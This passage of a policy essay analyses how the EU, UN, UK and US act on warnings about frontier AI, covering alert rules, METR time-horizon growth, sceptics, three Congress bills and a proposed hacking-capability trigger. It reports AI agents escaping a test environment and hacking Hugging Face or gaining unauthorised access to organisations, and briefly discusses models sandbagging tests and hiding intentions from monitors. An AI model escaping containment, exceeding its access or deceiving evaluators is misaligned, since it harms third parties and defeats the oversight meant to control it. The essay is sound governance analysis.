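Members who suspect a problem may also struggle to get evidence. Only a member already in charge of a panel task can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. At least 20 members must support the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it. The Commission pays members only for tasks the Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

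### Has the panel sent an alert?

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

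A 2026 amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which affect banks among others (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models still became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 9 October the office had begun using the Commission's powers to send formal requests to leading providers. The panel met that day to discuss the incidents and later contributed questions for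 OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say how often their models had broken out, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

The panel does not appear to have sent an alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of its November meeting mentions none. The AI Office can use its powers without an alert, but a complete alert on 2 August would have forced the Office to decide by 16 August, nearly eight weeks before the panel's October meeting. The Office might still have decided to wait for the companies' documents.

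The main legal doubt is whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies here. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the question. If the lawyers are right, an alert about an unreleased model could fail however good its evidence was.

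Enforcement also takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to back the full use of these powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims about their own models, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

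### Scores on the eight features

| Feature | Safety report | UN panel | EU alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No: all governments | No: all governments | Yes: AI Office |
| Access | Partly: governments' nominees and summits | Partly: delegations at the Dialogue | Yes: goes straight to the regulator |
| Timing | Partly: before summits, but yearly | Partly: days before the Dialogue | Partly: at any time, but perhaps only for released models |
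| Openness | Yes: published | Yes: published | Unclear: rules do not mention alerts |
| Duty to respond | No | No | Partly: decision in two weeks, reasons not required |
| Tracking | No | No | Partly: panel members advise on measures |
| Protected money | No | No | No |
| Trigger | No | No | Partly: a vote starts a review, not an action |

The EU alert scores best because it concerns one model and goes to one office with legal powers. No comparable office is responsible for acting on a warning that AI safeguards are falling behind. But the EU alert's scores are based on rules that nobody has yet used, while the other two bodies have already published warnings.

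The three bodies are less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel, according to the European Commission. This overlap helps them share knowledge, but a minister who hears the same warning from all three should not treat it as three separate confirmations.

### What the climate panel gained and lost

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, is the obvious model for an AI panel. Scientists write its reports, which assess policies but do not recommend any. Governments then approve the summary by consensus, line by line, with the scientists present to reject changes that contradict the evidence. Governments accept the much longer full report without negotiating each sentence.

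This makes it awkward for a government to dispute findings it has approved, and probably helps the findings influence decisions. In December 2015, governments asked the panel to study 1.5°C of warming, and it reported in October 2018. The British government then asked its Climate Change Committee for advice, and by June 2019 Britain had a legal target of net zero emissions. The climate panel supplied the evidence, and a national body advising those responsible for acting on it turned it into a recommendation. Worldwide, however, most governments have not acted fast enough despite the panel's authority, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the panel first reported.

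Approval by consensus can also remove inconvenient findings. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a report on reducing emissions. Far fewer ministers read the full report, which kept the material.

The climate panel's process is too slow for AI. Its last two reports on the physical science came out in 2013 and 2021. For the 2021 report, the scientists stopped accepting new studies at the end of January and published in August. At the rate the British institute measured, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would more than double in that time. By contrast, the UN's AI panel produced its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment.

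The delay comes mainly from drafting and several rounds of review, which took years. The line-by-line approval meeting in 2021 lasted two weeks. Governments could approve a page or two of key findings at each Global Dialogue without slowing the AI scientists much. The bigger danger is that a government could block a finding it disliked. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership, and countries with leading AI companies would have strong reasons to soften a sentence about those companies' models.

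### Should scientists recommend policy?

Keeping recommendations out of scientific reports lets governments agree on the facts while they disagree about what to do. Whether to delay a useful model because of a small chance of disaster depends on how people weigh its benefits against its risks, and scientists have no special authority on that judgment. Recommendations may also make readers distrust the evidence, and *Future Flooding* probably gained influence by making none.

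The first argument against leaving out recommendations is that a government cannot accept, refuse or carry out a general finding that safeguards are inadequate, and nobody can track whether it has done so. Such a finding also lacks the immediate step that Meyer wants warners to suggest. Experts still make political judgements when they choose which risks to emphasise, even if they recommend nothing. And the United States did not back the second safety report, despite its neutrality.

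*Future Flooding* suggests that a neutral study can succeed if a department is already writing a strategy and wants the evidence. Few governments have such a department for the dangers of frontier AI. Finland and Norway lead a proposal, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for a stronger international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

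Scientists could also give governments something definite to answer while staying neutral, by setting out several measures with the likely cost and effect of each and leaving the choice to ministers. Each government could then tell the next Global Dialogue which measures it had chosen, which ministry would carry them out and why it had rejected the others.

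## How AI differs and what proposed laws would add

Most of the earlier cases concern dangers that change slowly. Sea levels rise by millimetres a year, and a pandemic plan left unused for a year is nearly as useful as before. Once a pandemic starts, it spreads far faster than AI improves, but governments know years ahead roughly what they will need. A year of delay does more harm with AI because the danger changes in the meantime.

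### What a year's delay would miss

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It introduced this measure, called the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR estimates that the time horizon for its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

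At that rate, a delay of m months multiplies the horizon by 2^(m/3.6), so a one-year delay multiplies it by about ten. The British pandemic readiness board once went a year without meeting. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start of such a gap, they could do about ten-hour tasks by the next meeting.

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | EU decision on a formal alert | 1.1 times |
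| 90 days | Reply to American accident investigators | 1.8 times |
| 180 days | Reply to American federal auditors | 3.1 times |
| 12 months | Gap in the readiness board's meetings | 10 times |
| 18 months | Wait before most of a proposed US law, the SAFE AI Act, applies | 32 times |

This does not mean that AI becomes ten times as dangerous in a year. A model still fails half the tasks at its time horizon, and many dangerous activities are very unlike software tasks with checkable answers. Harm also depends on who can use the model, what it is connected to and how good the defences are. The danger may rise in steps. If an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, raising the time horizon from one hour to ten may add little danger, while raising it from ten to 20 may add a lot. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read too much into the trend, for example by concluding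 that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The trend could also slow.

The calculation does show how quickly a test result goes out of date. If a department takes six months to answer a finding about one model, the company will probably have released a better one by then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, whose company is one of those setting the pace of AI development, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

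The speed of AI development mostly makes it harder for governments to act on warnings, but it may also make the risk matter more to politicians now in office. No minister who read *Future Flooding* would still be in office in the 2080s, the period it looked ahead to. But if AI causes serious harm within four years, even a politician who thinks only about the current term has a reason to act.

### Evidence in private hands

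Anyone could read the river authority's measurements online during the Valencia flood, but the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to a few companies. Even a careful outside evaluator may have to take a company's word for some of it. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

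In September 2026, the American AI policy campaign group ARI and many other organisations told senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do (ARI, 2026). This is too strong, since the British and American institutes test some models before release. But the public sees only what companies and governments choose to publish. The American government has a framework for reviewing frontier models, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had to ask for a copy that Congress and the public could read.

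Getting warnings heeded is harder for AI than it was for floods, because outsiders cannot easily check whether a warning is well founded. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier AI companies, so a regulator would have far fewer organisations to deal with than a health department that needs the help of thousands of care homes.

### Sceptics of catastrophic risk

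AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, whereas hardly anyone contested the findings of *Future Flooding*, and pandemic experts agree that another pandemic will come.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a strong sceptical case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A model's abilities can improve quickly, but people still have to build products around it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Organisations are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes are most dangerous, because reliability is hard to achieve and regulators and courts punish failure. A capable system therefore does not automatically gain the power to do great harm.

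They also think people can control AI with ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. None of these requires proof that a model has good aims. They would rather strengthen the targets criminals might attack than try to keep models from criminals, since somebody will eventually copy or leak the technology. Restricting AI to a few approved companies could make society more fragile by concentrating power and leaving fewer people able to find flaws.

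Finally, they distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The expected-loss rule requires a probability, but there are no past cases or agreed theory from which to estimate one. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any guess at the probability will justify almost any precaution.

The incidents of 2026 fit this view only partly. AI agents broke into real systems during tests, before most businesses had seen the models, so slow adoption offered no protection. But people discovered the incidents, investigated them and changed their procedures, much as they would after an accident with any other technology. The main disagreement is whether ordinary controls will keep working when models are better than their supervisors at finding ways around them. In its October review, METR attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, which gives some reason to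 worry.

Disagreement about a risk makes precautions harder to adopt, but less so when they are cheap. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1 trillion, and worried experts put its chance at 5% while sceptics put it at 0.01%. A precaution that would prevent it for 1 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.1%, so the two groups disagree about whether to take it. Averaging their estimates gives about 2.5%, but nearly all of that comes from the 5% estimate, which the sceptics dispute. If the precaution costs 50 million, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and both groups should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks.

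### No catastrophe to count from

Britain can estimate its pandemic risk partly from past pandemics. No AI system has yet escaped control and caused a catastrophe, but the record is so short that it is little help in estimating the future risk. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were constant, the four years without one since the release of ChatGPT would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any annual chance up to 53%. For the 75-year record on the Ahr, the same calculation gives a limit of 3.9%. The chance for AI is surely not constant, because today's models can do things that those of 2022 could not.

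This should make uptake harder, since governments tend to respond more to real disasters than to simulated ones. But smaller incidents seem to have partly taken the place of a disaster. On 23 July 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would also let the government restrict or shut down risky models.

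A test result may have changed minds even earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among senior American officials after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. They had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Exercise Cygnus had no comparable effect on British ministers, perhaps because a model that finds flaws in real software is harder to dismiss than a simulated epidemic.

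### The cost of restraint when rivals carry on

A town that builds a dyke is safer whatever its neighbours do, but a company that delays an AI model may not be if its competitors carry on. If ten companies each create an equal share of the danger, one that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but removes at most a tenth of the danger, and less if its customers move to the other nine.

Countries face the same problem. An international agreement would spread the burden among them, but the American government's position at the India summit in February included the "rejection of global governance," according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

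Rivalry makes warnings that call for restraint much harder to act on than warnings about floods, but it matters far less for preparation. A hospital that installs security fixes faster is safer from every AI model, including those that foreign companies build, so a government can prepare in this way without waiting for anyone else.

### Are the warnings already being heeded?

Public opinion is one hopeful sign. Voters rarely notice preparation for floods, but AI has been a prominent public issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote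 on an AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

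The accord gave no dates at first. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

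The accord is more definite than much of the work after Cygnus, because each company is responsible for its own tasks and the dates are public. But the easiest tasks have the firmest deadlines. A company can hire an auditor in December and still be waiting for the audit a year later, because auditors have no deadline. So far, the government has accepted the accord only in words.

Anthropic went further in one respect when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

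These steps required the company to give something up, which makes them better evidence of concern than a signature. They probably did little to delay dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, and other companies continue their work. Anthropic also made the decision itself and could reverse it, so it is weak evidence of how a government would respond.

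### Three proposals in Congress

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals that now address frontier AI most directly. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while allowing states to keep stronger laws.

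| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator |
| Duty to respond | No known deadline for the regulator | Partly: a release needs a decision | No known deadline for the regulator |
| Trigger | Weak: power to block, no binding federal standards | Yes: no release without approval | Partly: federal standards, secretary may block |
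| Access to evidence | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the think tank FAI. The revised version would not override them, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

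Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to creating a duty to respond. A company could not release an advanced model until the regulator had decided, so it would have a strong reason to press for an answer. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). That requirement would cover careless companies that refuse voluntary evaluators.

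The SAFE AI Act would give government the best access to evidence because government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds incident reporting and civil penalties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, or five doublings at METR's current rate.

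All three proposals would fill the largest gaps in the American system by putting a body with legal powers in charge and ending the government's dependence on companies' permission. They would do less about the other gaps. A Commerce regulator could block a model, but it could not install security fixes in a hospital. It would also need far more money than CAISI has had. Discussing an earlier plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

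None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### How a trigger for AI could work

A trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, an action and someone who must take it. It should also have an end date, so that a temporary precaution does not become permanent by neglect.

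A trigger based on hacking ability could use the British institute's simulated company network. Before release, testers would run a new model ten times with its safeguards off. If it took over a well-defended network at least five times without help, its developer would have to limit it to approved security teams for 60 days. On the same day, the national cyber security agency would warn hospitals and power companies, and a reserve fund would start paying for urgent fixes. Within 14 days, a named minister would have to shorten, keep or extend the restriction and publish the reasons.

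Claude Mythos Preview would not have set off this trigger in April, because the network it defeated was weakly defended. GPT-6.2 Astra would have set it off in November, about a week before its launch. But a setup error had given Astra a head start, which shows one way the trigger could misfire. A company facing a 60-day delay would reasonably demand a new test.

Chance can cause errors too. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still reach the trigger of five successes in ten runs about 3% of the time. Testing 30 such models a year would produce roughly one false alarm. A much more capable model, with a true success rate of 70%, would fall short of the trigger about 5% of the time. More runs would reduce both kinds of error, but they take time and money.

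A model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this and concluded that it was unlikely. Such checks will become less reassuring if models learn to hide their intentions. The trigger would also do little about an equally capable foreign model that anyone can download.

The opposite problem is a trigger that goes off for every new model. If abilities keep improving at their recent rate, most frontier models may soon exceed any fixed threshold, and officials will start treating the trigger as routine. The agency would have to review the threshold every few months and raise it only if defences had improved.

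A threshold can also be too high. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

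The precise-looking numbers in Anthropic's draft describe a predicted disaster, so officials would have to forecast the damage and show that it was imminent. A company could dispute every step while the model remained on sale. By contrast, testers can count successful attacks on a simulated network before anyone is hurt.
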